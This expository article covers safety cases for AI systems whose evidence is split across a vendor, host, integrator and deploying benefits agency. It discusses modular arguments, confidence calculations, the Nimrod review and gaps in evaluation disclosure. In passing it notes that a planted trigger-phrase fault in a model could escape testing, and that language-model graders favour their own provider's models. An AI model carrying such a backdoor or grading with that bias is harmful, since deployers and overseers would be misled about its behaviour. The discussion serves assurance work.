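# Maintaining Safety Evidence Across Multi-Party AI Supply Chains

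## Safety cases and the organisations behind an AI system

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and some medical devices, usually for a regulator who must decide whether the system may operate. The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments about other properties, such as security. An AI system can have a safety case too, but several companies usually hold the evidence for it, and each can change its part of the system without the others knowing.

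Safety cases developed largely in British industry. Nuclear engineers began writing them in the late 1950s, after the 1957 accident at the Windscale reactor, and 1965 legislation made them compulsory. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry too. Older rules had mostly prescribed specific precautions for companies to take. With a safety case, whoever creates the risk chooses the evidence and must explain why it is enough.

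Early safety cases were long prose documents, and reviewers could struggle to find the argument in them. In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of York devised a way to draw the argument as boxes and arrows. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) now sets out the rules for these diagrams. Its definition of an assurance case ties the argument to "a defined application in a defined environment". This restriction matters for AI because a general-purpose model has no single use. A benefits office, for example, can learn very little about how well a model will handle the office's letters from evidence that it summarises news articles well.

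### A small safety case

A hypothetical public agency pays welfare benefits and uses an AI assistant to draft letters that award benefits, refuse them or request documents. A caseworker reads each draft before sending it. The agency bought the assistant from an integrator, the contractor that built the product around a model. A model vendor trained the model and controls its versions. A host, in this case a cloud provider, runs the model on its own computers. The agency is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and answers for its effects.

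The agency's safety case starts from a claim, a statement that evidence or further claims must support. This top claim might be that the assistant is acceptably safe for drafting benefit letters that a caseworker checks. Nobody can test that directly, so the agency breaks it down into a separate claim for each way a letter can harm its reader: giving a wrong amount or deadline, leaving out the right to appeal, or revealing another person's details. The reasoning that connects the top claim to the lower ones is called a strategy in the notation.

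Each branch has to end in evidence. For amounts and deadlines, suppose the integrator ran the assistant on 500 closed cases and compared its drafts with the letters caseworkers had sent. Context limits the scope of the claim, here to letters in English about housing and disability benefits under this year's rules. It applies to the whole argument beneath the claim, so a test under last year's rules would be out of scope. An assumption is what the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group calls an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", one the author relies on and openly leaves unproved. The agency's most important assumption is that the model its caseworkers use today is the model the integrator tested.

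A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Suppose the agency learns that the vendor has replaced the model since the 500-case test. The test report is still accurate, because the integrator did run those cases and get those results, but the step from the report to a claim about today's drafts fails. The working group warns that people readily attack valid evidence when they should attack the inference from it, and then misjudge which other parts of the argument fail. Deciding how much of the argument is affected takes expert judgement. The agency's claim about amounts is unsupported if the 500 cases were its only evidence, but it may survive on weaker support if the agency also has three months of caseworkers' corrections to drafts from the new model.

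The working group itself points out that a tidy diagram does not make the argument true. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, complained that a safety case that starts from the conclusion "acceptably safe" can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. An agency that has already signed the contract may be tempted to start from the same conclusion. The obvious protection is to look for defeaters, but other firms hold most of the facts needed to find them.

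### Who holds which evidence

The links from a claim about the deployed assistant back to the tests, records and people that support it form an evidence chain. For the benefit letters it runs through four organisations. Contracts differ, but a typical division looks like this:

| Evidence | Usual holder | Why the agency needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Test data and detailed results for the model | Vendor | To judge whether the tests resemble benefit letters |
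| Weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) | Vendor, with a working copy at the host | To examine the model itself, or confirm which one is running |
| Version history | Vendor | To know whether old results describe the current model |
| Serving settings (hardware, numerical precision, the software that runs the model) | Host | To know whether the tests ran under the same conditions |
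| Prompts and filters | Vendor and integrator, each its own layer | To know which instructions shape the drafts |
| Usage logs | Host and integrator, in part the agency | To find errors after launch |
| Complaints and corrected letters | Agency | To learn which errors caseworkers miss |

The last row is easy to overlook. The vendor may have tested the model on thousands of tasks and still not know that claimants keep phoning about a misleading sentence on appeals.

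Responsibility for a single row of the table can itself be split between firms. A system prompt, for example, is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how vendors write a base layer and other firms add their own, each seeing only its own contribution, so that in some supply chains no one is well placed to know the full instructions. Asking the model is not a reliable way to find out, because a prompt that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service suggests to its customers tells the model to decline to reveal its rules.

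The hidden layers can affect how a system treats people. Neumann and colleagues tested six commercial models with 50 demographic descriptors, placing information about the audience in the system prompt, in the user's message or nowhere. Every model produced more biased descriptions of demographic groups when the information was in the system prompt. In tasks about allocating resources, that placement could also move the models' rankings further from the baseline. An integrator that writes "the reader receives disability benefit" into the system prompt is therefore making a choice that can affect fairness, and the agency may never see it. Newer models may well respond differently from those tested, which included Claude 3.5 Haiku. The secrecy results from how firms sell their products, and it also limited the researchers, who could vary the deployer's layer but had no access to the vendors'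 layers.

According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), users may not learn of a risk because suppliers withhold what they know, most likely for commercial confidentiality. But a supplier may also be unaware that it has created a risk, or the risk may come from the interaction of several firms' parts and appear only in use. Disclosure rules would help with confidentiality, but not with risks that no supplier knows about. To find those, someone has to test the assembled assistant on the kinds of letters it handles in practice.

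### The accountability horizon

With organisations as points and supply as arrows, the agency's arrangement becomes a directed graph:

vendor → host → integrator → agency

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term accountability horizon for the point in a supply chain beyond which an actor cannot see. An organisation generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those deal with, but it may know nothing about the rest of the chain. It may also know who a supplier is without knowing much about the supplier's work. Vendors often do not know how customers will use a model, while deployers typically lack access to the model and often to information about its training and testing. Vendors also update their models regularly, and customers may have neither the visibility nor the staff to reassess them.

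Assessing an AI system's risks requires knowing how it was made and what people use it for, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many supply chains no actor knows enough about both. They conclude that risk management is arguably the wrong basis for governing these systems. The objection also applies to safety cases, which are a way of managing risk. It seems right when an agency writes the whole argument from the information it happens to have. It is weaker against a safety case that marks each thing taken on trust as an assumption and names the firm that could confirm it, though this still depends on the firm having kept the record. Cobbe and colleagues note that organisations may not know what information to retain if they do not know to whom they will be accountable, so some of the evidence an agency later asks for may not exist.

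Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, put the same idea in mathematical form. They write a supply chain as a graph G = (V, E), where V is a set of components, such as models and datasets, and each edge in E runs from one component to another that depends on it. A component's ancestors are all the components it depends on, directly or indirectly. If its owner can see m steps back along the edges, interactions between ancestors more than m steps away are hidden. If we apply this to organisations, with m = 1 for the agency, the agency sees only the integrator. The host is two steps back and the vendor three, so a decision between them to serve a cheaper, compressed copy of the model at busy hours would be a hidden interaction.

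Hopkins and colleagues also describe dispersed control, where a downstream firm cannot restore the behaviour it had before some upstream changes by altering its own component. The integrator could spend a month rewriting prompts after a model update and still not get the old assistant back. Information can also become less reliable along the chain, even when firms are willing to share it. In a case study that combined theory and experiments, the same researchers found that explanations of a system's outputs become less faithful as the supply chain grows longer and wider.

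These arguments are mostly conceptual, and there is little survey evidence on how much of their AI supply chains organisations can see. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a British white paper from Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, reports that 78% of workshop participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and that 28% of participants' organisations had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems. Only 18 people from 13 organisations completed the survey behind the workshop, so the percentages probably represent 14 and five answers. People who attend a workshop on supply chain security are also likely to worry about it more than most. The results are consistent with the conceptual arguments but cannot show how common the problem is.

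### What a public map can show

An agency might hope to trace its suppliers from public records. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used such records to build a public dataset of links between organisations across the AI industry. They started from 36 model providers and ran automated web searches for partnerships, deals and investments in each month from November 2022. They then used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. The dataset links about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after the researchers dropped those that appear only once or twice. They checked 50 random entries by hand and found that 45 were right on every field examined, one had the wrong status, and four had sources that could no longer be checked.

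Public agencies are near the downstream end of the AI supply network. Cen and colleagues scored organisations in this network with SpringRank, which measures how far upstream each one is. The chip manufacturer TSMC scored highest, at 1.60, while US federal agencies scored −0.70 and the US military −0.67, both among the five lowest. A buyer that far downstream has many organisations upstream of it, and if it can see only a step or two up the chain, it knows a small share of them.

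The network also changes quickly. In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's commercial services were available only through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The 2026 dataset includes a record of OpenAI serving its models through Google Cloud as well. An agency can therefore no longer infer the host from the vendor's name and has to ask.

The map leaves out private deals, as Cen and colleagues acknowledge, and this seriously limits its use to the benefits agency. Its coverage is also densest around the large model providers and relies mainly on sources in English. About 80% of the relationships, counted month by month, appear in only one document, whereas the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership appears in 35 for April 2026 alone. A contract between a mid-sized integrator and a benefits office may never appear in the news. Where the map does record a link, it could help the agency work out whom to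 ask, but it shows only that one firm supplies another, not the model version, the tests behind it or the date of the last change.

### Three gaps

The agency would need to ask for evaluation data, model internals and change records. Evaluation data are the test questions, the model's answers and the scoring rules behind a published result. Without them, the agency cannot tell whether a good score is relevant to its letters. Model internals are the weights and the computations inside the model. Outsiders need access to them to check a safety claim based on how the model works rather than on what it writes. Without change records, the agency cannot tell whether any of its evidence still describes the system its caseworkers are using.

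All of these gaps could exist with a single supplier, but divided procurement widens them because each contract covers one delivery and nobody may be responsible for carrying evidence along the whole chain. The agency can question the integrator, but the integrator may have bought its model access on the host's standard terms. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a large provider depends very little on any one customer, while the customer may be unable to run its product without the provider. Contract terms requiring evidence to be passed down the chain are therefore hardest to get from the firms that hold most of that evidence.

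The dependence remains even if the argument is divided up along with the work. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* lets the author of one system's safety case argue that the system is safe given that another system is in a certain configuration. The integrator could write its part of the argument this way, taking the host's settings as given. Its argument would then hold for as long as the host left those settings alone, but the host, which has no contract with the agency, may have no duty to tell the agency when they change.

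## Combining several parties' evidence in one argument

An integrator that takes the host's settings as given has written one module of a larger safety case. In a modular safety case, each supplier argues for its own part and the deployer joins the parts. Each supplier promises that its part has a certain property, called the guarantee, as long as certain assumptions hold. The supplier can usually test the guarantee in-house, but the assumptions are about someone else's environment, so the deployer has to show that they hold there.

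A supplier's module supports the statement "if A, then G", where A is the supplier's assumptions and G is its guarantee. The deployer needs evidence that every A is true in its own setting, and an argument that all the Gs together are enough for the top claim. An agency that only files a supplier's test report has collected "if A, then G" without checking A. If the agency starts sending letters in Polish, for example, the integrator's guarantee about English letters stays true but does not cover the Polish ones.

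Modules fit together when one firm guarantees what another assumes. For example, the integrator assumes that the host runs a particular model version, and the host guarantees it. But two firms can each leave the same job to the other. The vendor may assume that someone downstream strips personal details out of the prompts, while the integrator leaves them in because it assumes the model will never repeat them. Both modules may be valid, yet a letter can still reveal a stranger's address. The deployer has to look for such gaps, since it may be the only party with a reason to read both modules.

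### The automotive precedent

Carmakers have long bought safety-critical parts from suppliers who do not know which car the parts will go into. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The maker of a microcontroller, for example, cannot know whether its chip will control brakes or windows, so it assumes a set of safety requirements and conditions of use, designs the chip to meet them and writes them down for customers. One condition might be that a separate circuit restarts the chip if it freezes.

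The carmaker then compares each assumption with its actual design. If the car has no restart circuit, then before relying on the chipmaker's conclusion, the carmaker must add one, have the chip changed, or show by analysis that the mismatch does no harm.

When a customer and a supplier share the development work, the standard requires a development interface agreement. The agreement names the person responsible for safety on each side and sets out who performs each safety activity, what evidence each side reviews and which documents they exchange. The parties settle these terms early, while the customer can still insist on them.

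The agency's model is a kind of safety element out of context, since the vendor trained it without benefit letters in mind, but the comparison is imperfect. A vendor or host can change a hosted model at any time, whereas a chip stays the same once it is in the car. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its vendor may never write down assumptions precise enough for a benefits office to check. An interface agreement binds only the two firms that sign it, so the integrator would have to pass on the host's and vendor's promises to the agency.

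If all four parties did write their modules down, the main entries might look like this:

| Party | Guarantee | Main assumption | Who could check the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The tested version states amounts and deadlines correctly | Benefit letters resemble the test cases | Agency, if it can see the test cases |
| Host | The computers run the tested version | The version label changes whenever the model does | Vendor |
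| Integrator | The filter stops drafts that omit the appeal right or expose someone else's details | Drafts keep the layout used to tune the filter | Integrator |
| Agency | A caseworker corrects the remaining errors | Caseworkers have time to read every draft | Agency |

### Adding up the doubts

Suppose the agency assigns each guarantee a doubt, which is its estimate of the probability that the guarantee is false in the agency's setting. It assigns 0.02 to the vendor's tests, 0.01 to the host's claim to run the tested version, 0.03 to the integrator's filter and 0.02 to its own human check. The top claim needs all four to be true.

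doubt in the top claim ≤ 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.08

The agency's confidence is therefore at least 0.92. The argument fails if any of the four claims is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of each claim's probability of being false. If two claims tend to fail together, the sum counts the overlap twice, which makes the result too cautious.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the same formula for any number of claims. Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and judging assurance cases. They introduced it in a manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), after seeing that existing assurance cases did not work well for machine learning and other new technology. The sum-of-doubts bound is useful to the agency because it does not depend on how the four claims are related. If the claims were independent, the agency could multiply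 the four confidences and get 0.922. If nothing else could fail unless the filter did, its confidence would be 0.97. The agency cannot tell which is closer to the truth, but 0.92 is safe in every case.

The figure is easy to misread. It does not mean that 92% of letters are right. It is the agency's confidence that the argument holds, and Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that connects such confidence to risk:

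R = P × R(argument right) + (1 − P) × R(argument wrong)

Here P is the confidence and R the risk. Suppose the agency expects one harmful letter in 10,000 if its argument is right and 100 in 10,000 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.92, the overall risk is about nine in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

Suppose the host now switches to a different version of the model without telling anyone. An informed observer might raise the doubt about the host's claim from 0.01 to 0.30. The doubts then add up to 0.37, the bound on confidence falls to 0.63, and the expected number of harmful letters rises to about 38 in 10,000. The agency's file still shows 0.92, because nobody there has a reason to change it.

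Even 0.63 may be too high, because the integrator tuned its filter on drafts from the old model and the caseworkers learned to spot the old model's mistakes. The bound holds however the four claims are related, but only if all four doubts are current, and one change upstream can make several of them outdated.

The calculation also assumes that the four claims are enough. Bloomfield and Rushby record such conditions in what they call a sideclaim, which needs its own support. If the agency has a doubt of 0.05 about whether it has thought of every way a letter can do harm, it can add that to the other doubts, which lowers the original 0.92 to 0.87.

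### Why such numbers are disputed

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the sum of doubts for general use. The calculated confidence shrinks with every level of the argument, so the top claim in a large safety case always ends up with a very low figure, however good the argument is. The lower bound on confidence can even fall to zero, which makes it uninformative. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to the claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. That required detecting a novel attack, updating the safety case and removing the system, for which they estimated confidences of 48%, 81% and 56%. The doubts add up to 115%, so the bound is zero. Multiplying the confidences gives about 22%, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider exact here because each estimate assumes the earlier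 steps succeeded.

They now choose a formula according to why an argument has several claims. In their illustration, three claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 yield anything from 0.55 to 0.997, depending on the formula. The agency might argue that either its filter or its caseworkers would be enough to catch a bad draft, so both would have to fail for one to get through. If they fail independently, the two doubts multiply to 0.0006, and confidence in the whole argument rises from 0.92 to about 0.97. But caseworkers who know there is a filter may read less carefully. The cautious formula for that situation counts only the better safeguard and gives 0.95. To choose between the formulas, the agency would have to find out how often caseworkers catch what the filter misses.

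The best-known criticism of such methods comes from Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA, who examined 12 of them and, as Bloomfield and Rushby recount, constructed examples in which all of them gave implausible results. In one example, confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 85% to 0.01%, yet confidence that the system was safe fell only from about 89% to 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that an assessor should calculate confidence only after the argument has passed a logical review, and that no reviewer would pass a claim held with 0.01% confidence. This answers the example but helps the agency less, because its host's claim would pass a logical review when the fact that refutes it is in someone else's records.

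Practitioners seem unconvinced too. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 of them for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, and at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence. Some doubted that a nuanced judgement could be "reduced to a number". The same study describes the alternative of counting defeaters, or reasons for doubt. An agency that has listed eight and resolved six writes 6|8, read as "six out of eight". This avoids false precision, but it gives trivial and grave doubts equal weight and leaves out any that nobody has thought of.

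It is also unclear which organisation should supply the numbers. The vendor knows the most about its tests but benefits from a low doubt. The agency benefits less but may never have seen the tests, in which case its 0.02 mostly measures how much it trusts the vendor. Barrett and colleagues expected comparisons to be useful to decision makers even if no absolute figure could be trusted, and comparing the doubts seems sensible here. Raising each doubt in turn would show the agency that the host's claim, the smallest of the four on paper, could if wrong do the most damage without anyone in the office noticing.

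Small doubts that each firm accepts can also add up to too many across a supply chain. Bloomfield and Rushby allow an assessor to leave minor doubts unresolved as long as there are not too many. Ten warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable, but 100 would not. In a supply chain, three firms may each accept ten warnings without anyone checking the total.

### How a safety case expires

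A safety case can stop being valid without anyone editing it. Four kinds of event do this, and different parties see them:

| Event | Example in the benefits office | Who sees it directly | Who may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changed component | The vendor retrains the model, or the host compresses it | Vendor or host | Integrator and agency |
| A broken assumption | A backlog leaves caseworkers one minute per draft instead of five | Agency | All the suppliers |
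| A new use | Staff begin drafting replies to appeals with the assistant | Agency, perhaps the integrator through its logs | Vendor and host |
| A new defeater | Another customer finds that the model confuses two kinds of deadline | That customer, and the vendor if the customer reports it | Everyone else |

The agency, like the suppliers, may fail to report relevant events. It is best placed to observe two of these events, but it may not realise that either matters to anyone else. A manager who cuts checking time to clear a backlog is unlikely to think of this as a change to a safety case, but the integrator may have relied on the five minutes of checking when it decided how strict to make its filter.

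New defeaters are the hardest to track because they can appear anywhere. The vendor is often best placed to collect them because it hears from many customers, but it has to work out which customers each fault affects.

Under Assurance 2.0, confidence in a case requires, among other things, that no credible new information would change the assessment. This standard will be hard to meet in a multi-party case, because the host may already have information that would change the agency's assessment. The agency can at least reduce the time it takes to find out. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) proposes that organisations using AI agents keep explicit track of their assumptions and invalidate them when a system changes. One of its proposed measures is "invalidation latency", in effect the time this takes. If the model changes on 3 March and the agency finds out on 24 March, the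 latency is 21 days. At 1,000 letters a day, the agency has sent 21,000 letters under an argument that was no longer valid.

### The objection that AI does not come in modules

Hopkins and colleagues dispute the assumption made so far, that AI components work like parts of a car. They write that Lego bricks keep their shape and colour when connected, whereas AI components tend to mix "much like a blended soup". For example, when a firm fine-tunes an existing model by training it further on the firm's own data, nobody can easily tell from the finished model what each ingredient contributed. Hopkins and colleagues formally define this problem as a lack of uniqueness, meaning that different combinations of upstream steps could have produced a component that behaves in exactly the same way.

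Strictly, this definition is about tracing a result back to its causes, whereas a modular safety case needs a property of a part to survive when the part joins the others. Hopkins and colleagues also have evidence on this. In one of their case studies, a base model that satisfied certain definitions of fairness changed the trade-off between fairness and performance in models built on it, even when the later developer used a different definition. The property that the upstream firm had chosen and tested did not carry over unchanged to the downstream models.

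The prompt, model and filter in the benefits assistant can interact, even though they are separate pieces and the assistant looks more modular than a fine-tuned model. Suppose the vendor shows that the model nearly always mentions the right to appeal, and the integrator shows that its filter removes anything resembling legal advice. Both claims could be accurate while the filter deletes the sentence about appeals. More evidence for either claim would not reveal this, so somebody has to run the model and filter together and read the letters they produce.

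The natural reply is to narrow the guarantees in each module. Suppliers can guarantee matters of record, such as which version is running or when it last changed, because these stay true whatever the firms combine. Claims about behaviour would then depend on tests of the assembled assistant, with its real prompts and filters. The vendor's results would help the agency decide what to test, but the claim about benefit letters would no longer depend on them.

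Testing the whole system meets the objection for common errors that a reader can see in a letter. It takes more work, because every change requires a new test of the whole, and reuse was much of the appeal of modules. It is also weak against rare errors. If a tester finds no faults in 500 letters, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. For an agency that sends 200,000 letters a year, that is up to 1,200 faulty letters. The test would probably also miss a fault that someone planted in the model to appear only in response to a particular phrase, so evidence about how the vendor trained and protected the model still matters. The results apply only to the version tested, so the agency still depends on the host's claim.

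### Starting from the whole system

Researchers at the University of York start instead from the system in use. Their BIG (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded) argument is a general pattern for AI safety cases. It treats safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, links the social and technical parts of the argument so that a reader can trace one to the other, and builds on established safety practice. The University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* (2025) describes it as a whole-system approach that covers both the technical level and the sociotechnical level, which includes the people and organisations around the technology.

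The argument starts at the top with claims about whether the use is acceptable to the people it affects. It then moves down to claims that the complete system is safe in its setting, and finally to claims that the AI component meets the system's requirements for it. The order is reversed for a safety element out of context, because its supplier has to guess those requirements.

The benefits agency might start its argument with a claimant who misses the deadline for an appeal. To prevent this, the letter must state the right date. The agency may then notice that its case-management software already holds the date and can print it in a fixed paragraph, so the model never has to write it. The vendor's evidence about deadlines then matters much less. An agency that started with the vendor's test report would be less likely to think of this solution.

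The agency can work downwards to identify exactly what it needs to know about the model and still find no one who will provide that information. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, build on the BIG argument to look at general-purpose AI in safety-critical settings. They warn that the way developers make these components can be too complex for established assurance methods, which are tied to a particular context.

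### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, refuelled in mid-air over Helmand province in Afghanistan, then caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Three organisations had worked on the aircraft's safety case, which should have identified the danger. Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, investigated for the government, which published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

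The Haddon-Cave report's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the fire to design decisions made over two decades. In about 1969 the manufacturer fitted a duct that carried very hot air through the lower part of the aircraft. Its successor company added a cooling system with more hot ducting in about 1979 and permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in a compartment near the hot duct and ignited. The compartment had no automatic fire suppression, and the crew could not reach it. Someone who studied only the refuelling equipment could easily have missed the danger from the hot duct.

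New regulations in 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the company that had inherited the design, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, which was the client, completed the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, had both labels. At handover meetings in 2004, according to the Review, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained open. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without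 reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a later speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss had played no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed, yet they were the most likely to come across new defeaters. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which the Review says should have been a "wake up call".

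In the terms of a modular safety case, each party took another's work as a guarantee and left the assumptions unchecked. The client relied on the manufacturer to have dealt with the hazards and on the adviser to have confirmed it, while the adviser relied on what it heard at meetings. All of them shared an underlying assumption that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway". Three signatures therefore provided much less assurance than three independent checks would have. An agency would make the same mistake if it multiplied the doubts of its integrator, its auditor and its own staff as if they were independent, when all three were relying on one report from the vendor.

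In Haddon-Cave's view, a party that shared the work could still bear much of the blame. The Review assigned "substantial responsibility" to both BAE Systems and the project team, which had "outsourced its thinking", and a share to QinetiQ. It also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, where a target of reducing costs by 20% had drawn attention away from safety. BAE Systems (2009) replied that it had learnt from mistakes in its safety review. It also maintained that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* records. Most of the wreckage did disappear, although British and American air safety agencies confirmed the main conclusions of the original inquiry. The criticism of the safety case does not depend on the cause of the accident, because H73 was open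 and unclassified in any case.

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He wanted the armed services and their regulator to write them in-house, with a major role for operators and maintainers, and to keep a single risk register for each type of aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. *Nimrod Review*, a statement from that December (Haddon-Cave, 2009), reports that the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. DE&S, the ministry's procurement arm, counts the creation of an independent Military Aviation Authority among the most significant results.

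A benefits agency could follow much of this advice. It could write the top of the argument itself, keep one list of open doubts for the whole chain and ask caseworkers what goes wrong with the letters. But the Nimrod team could have found H73 by reading a report it already had, whereas the agency may need test results that the vendor has never released.

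## Evaluation results without the underlying tests

AI vendors usually publish safety results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A benefits agency may never receive other evidence about the model it depends on, so it has to decide which claims in its safety case, if any, the card's scores can support.

### From a published score to a benefit letter

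OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports a safety measure called "not_unsafe". OpenAI gave the model conversations representative of difficult examples from real use and checked whether its output broke OpenAI's own content policies. The company built the test around cases its existing models did not yet handle well and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

Suppose the agency's vendor publishes a score of this kind, 0.97, with only a short description of the test. The integrator quotes the score in its bid, and somebody at the agency files it as evidence that drafts state amounts and deadlines correctly. The score cannot support that claim, because a letter that gives a claimant 14 days to appeal instead of 30 breaks no content policy and would count as "not unsafe". So would a refusal to write the letter. At most, the score is evidence that drafts seldom contain abuse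 or other forbidden content. Because the test used unusually hard cases, the rate of such content in benefit letters is probably well below 3%, but the agency cannot work out how far below.

The agency cannot check the 0.97 because it has neither the conversations nor the model's replies. Even if the score is correct, it was measured on other tasks, and perhaps with other languages and users. These are separate problems. If the vendor handed over every conversation, the agency could confirm the score but would still know nothing about how the model handles deadlines. If the vendor tested 500 benefit letters and published only a percentage, the test would cover the right subject, but the agency would have no way to check the result.

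Evaluators treat relevance as a question of validity. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, distinguishes two kinds in *Best Practice* (2026), its guidance for third-party evaluators. A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is meant to measure, and external validity if its results hold in real conditions. A count of policy violations has no construct validity as a measure of whether deadlines are correct, and a test in English may lack external validity for letters in Polish.

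### What a usable record contains

Canada's innovation ministry, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks evaluators to give enough detail for others to repeat a test or to understand how it relates to their own use. For the benefits agency, a usable record would contain the following:

| Part of the record | What the agency could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Test items and prompts | Whether any of them resemble benefit letters, and in which languages |
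| Scoring rule and grader | What counted as an error, and who or what decided |
| Sample size | How far chance could have moved the score |
| Model version and settings | Whether the vendor tested the model the agency uses |
| Inference engine (the software that runs the model) | Whether the test conditions match those at the agency's host |
| Filters on or off | Whether the score belongs to the model alone or to the model with its safeguards |
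| Failures | Whether the errors were misspelt names or wrong deadlines |

Sample size is easy to report and affects how precise a score is. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better. By the same calculation, the interval for the agency's score of 0.97 would be roughly 92% to 99% if the vendor used 100 conversations, and 96.6% to 97.3% if it used 10,000. Both intervals apply only to new cases that resemble the tested ones. NIST warns in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that common ways of reporting benchmarks may fail to quantify uncertainty accurately or may conflate different notions of performance.

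The grader is often another language model, and the choice of grader can affect the results. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) removed clinical details from medical conversations and had language models judge whether the tested models responded with suitable caution. The judges agreed only moderately, and they tended to give higher ratings to models from their own provider, which changed which model looked least overconfident. An agency comparing two bids could choose the worse model for the same reason.

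Vendors do publish some of these details. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* states that the company runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting, to reflect most use, and capability tests at the highest. An integrator that quotes a safety score and a capability score from that document is describing two configurations, and the assistant may run in neither. Scores can also depend on which filters are active. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable adds classifiers that screen for unwanted content, so a score for one may not apply to the other.

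A long card can still omit a number that a reader needs. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, tries to check a claim about OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI had not reported how often an earlier model behaved correctly in one group of test runs, so the critic had to estimate that rate from other figures.

### How much vendors disclose

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined which details accompanied about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the results omitted at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. The settings most often missing were the limit on output length and the temperature, which controls how much the output varies. For 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders supplied an average of 16.6%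 of the basic settings, and the developers supplied none. The benchmarks themselves were also poorly documented, with a median equivalent to three of 28 fields completed.

A blank field shows only that the setting is missing from the public record. The vendor may have it on file, so the agency has reason to ask. But the researchers' list of basic settings leaves out hardware, so even a record with every setting on the list would not show whether results carry over from one host to another.

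The agency is also unlikely to find a second organisation's results for comparison. Reuel and colleagues found that for 98.2% of pairings, only one party had reported results. In 181 groups of results, more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of these groups the scores differed by more than the researchers' threshold of 5%. Some of these differences may come from chance or different set-ups, but a reader cannot tell because the settings are missing.

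*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to stricter scoring, since the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several harder to meet. But some companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. Most companies published evaluations, often with too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. The scores cover flagship models as of May 2025, so newer documents may differ.

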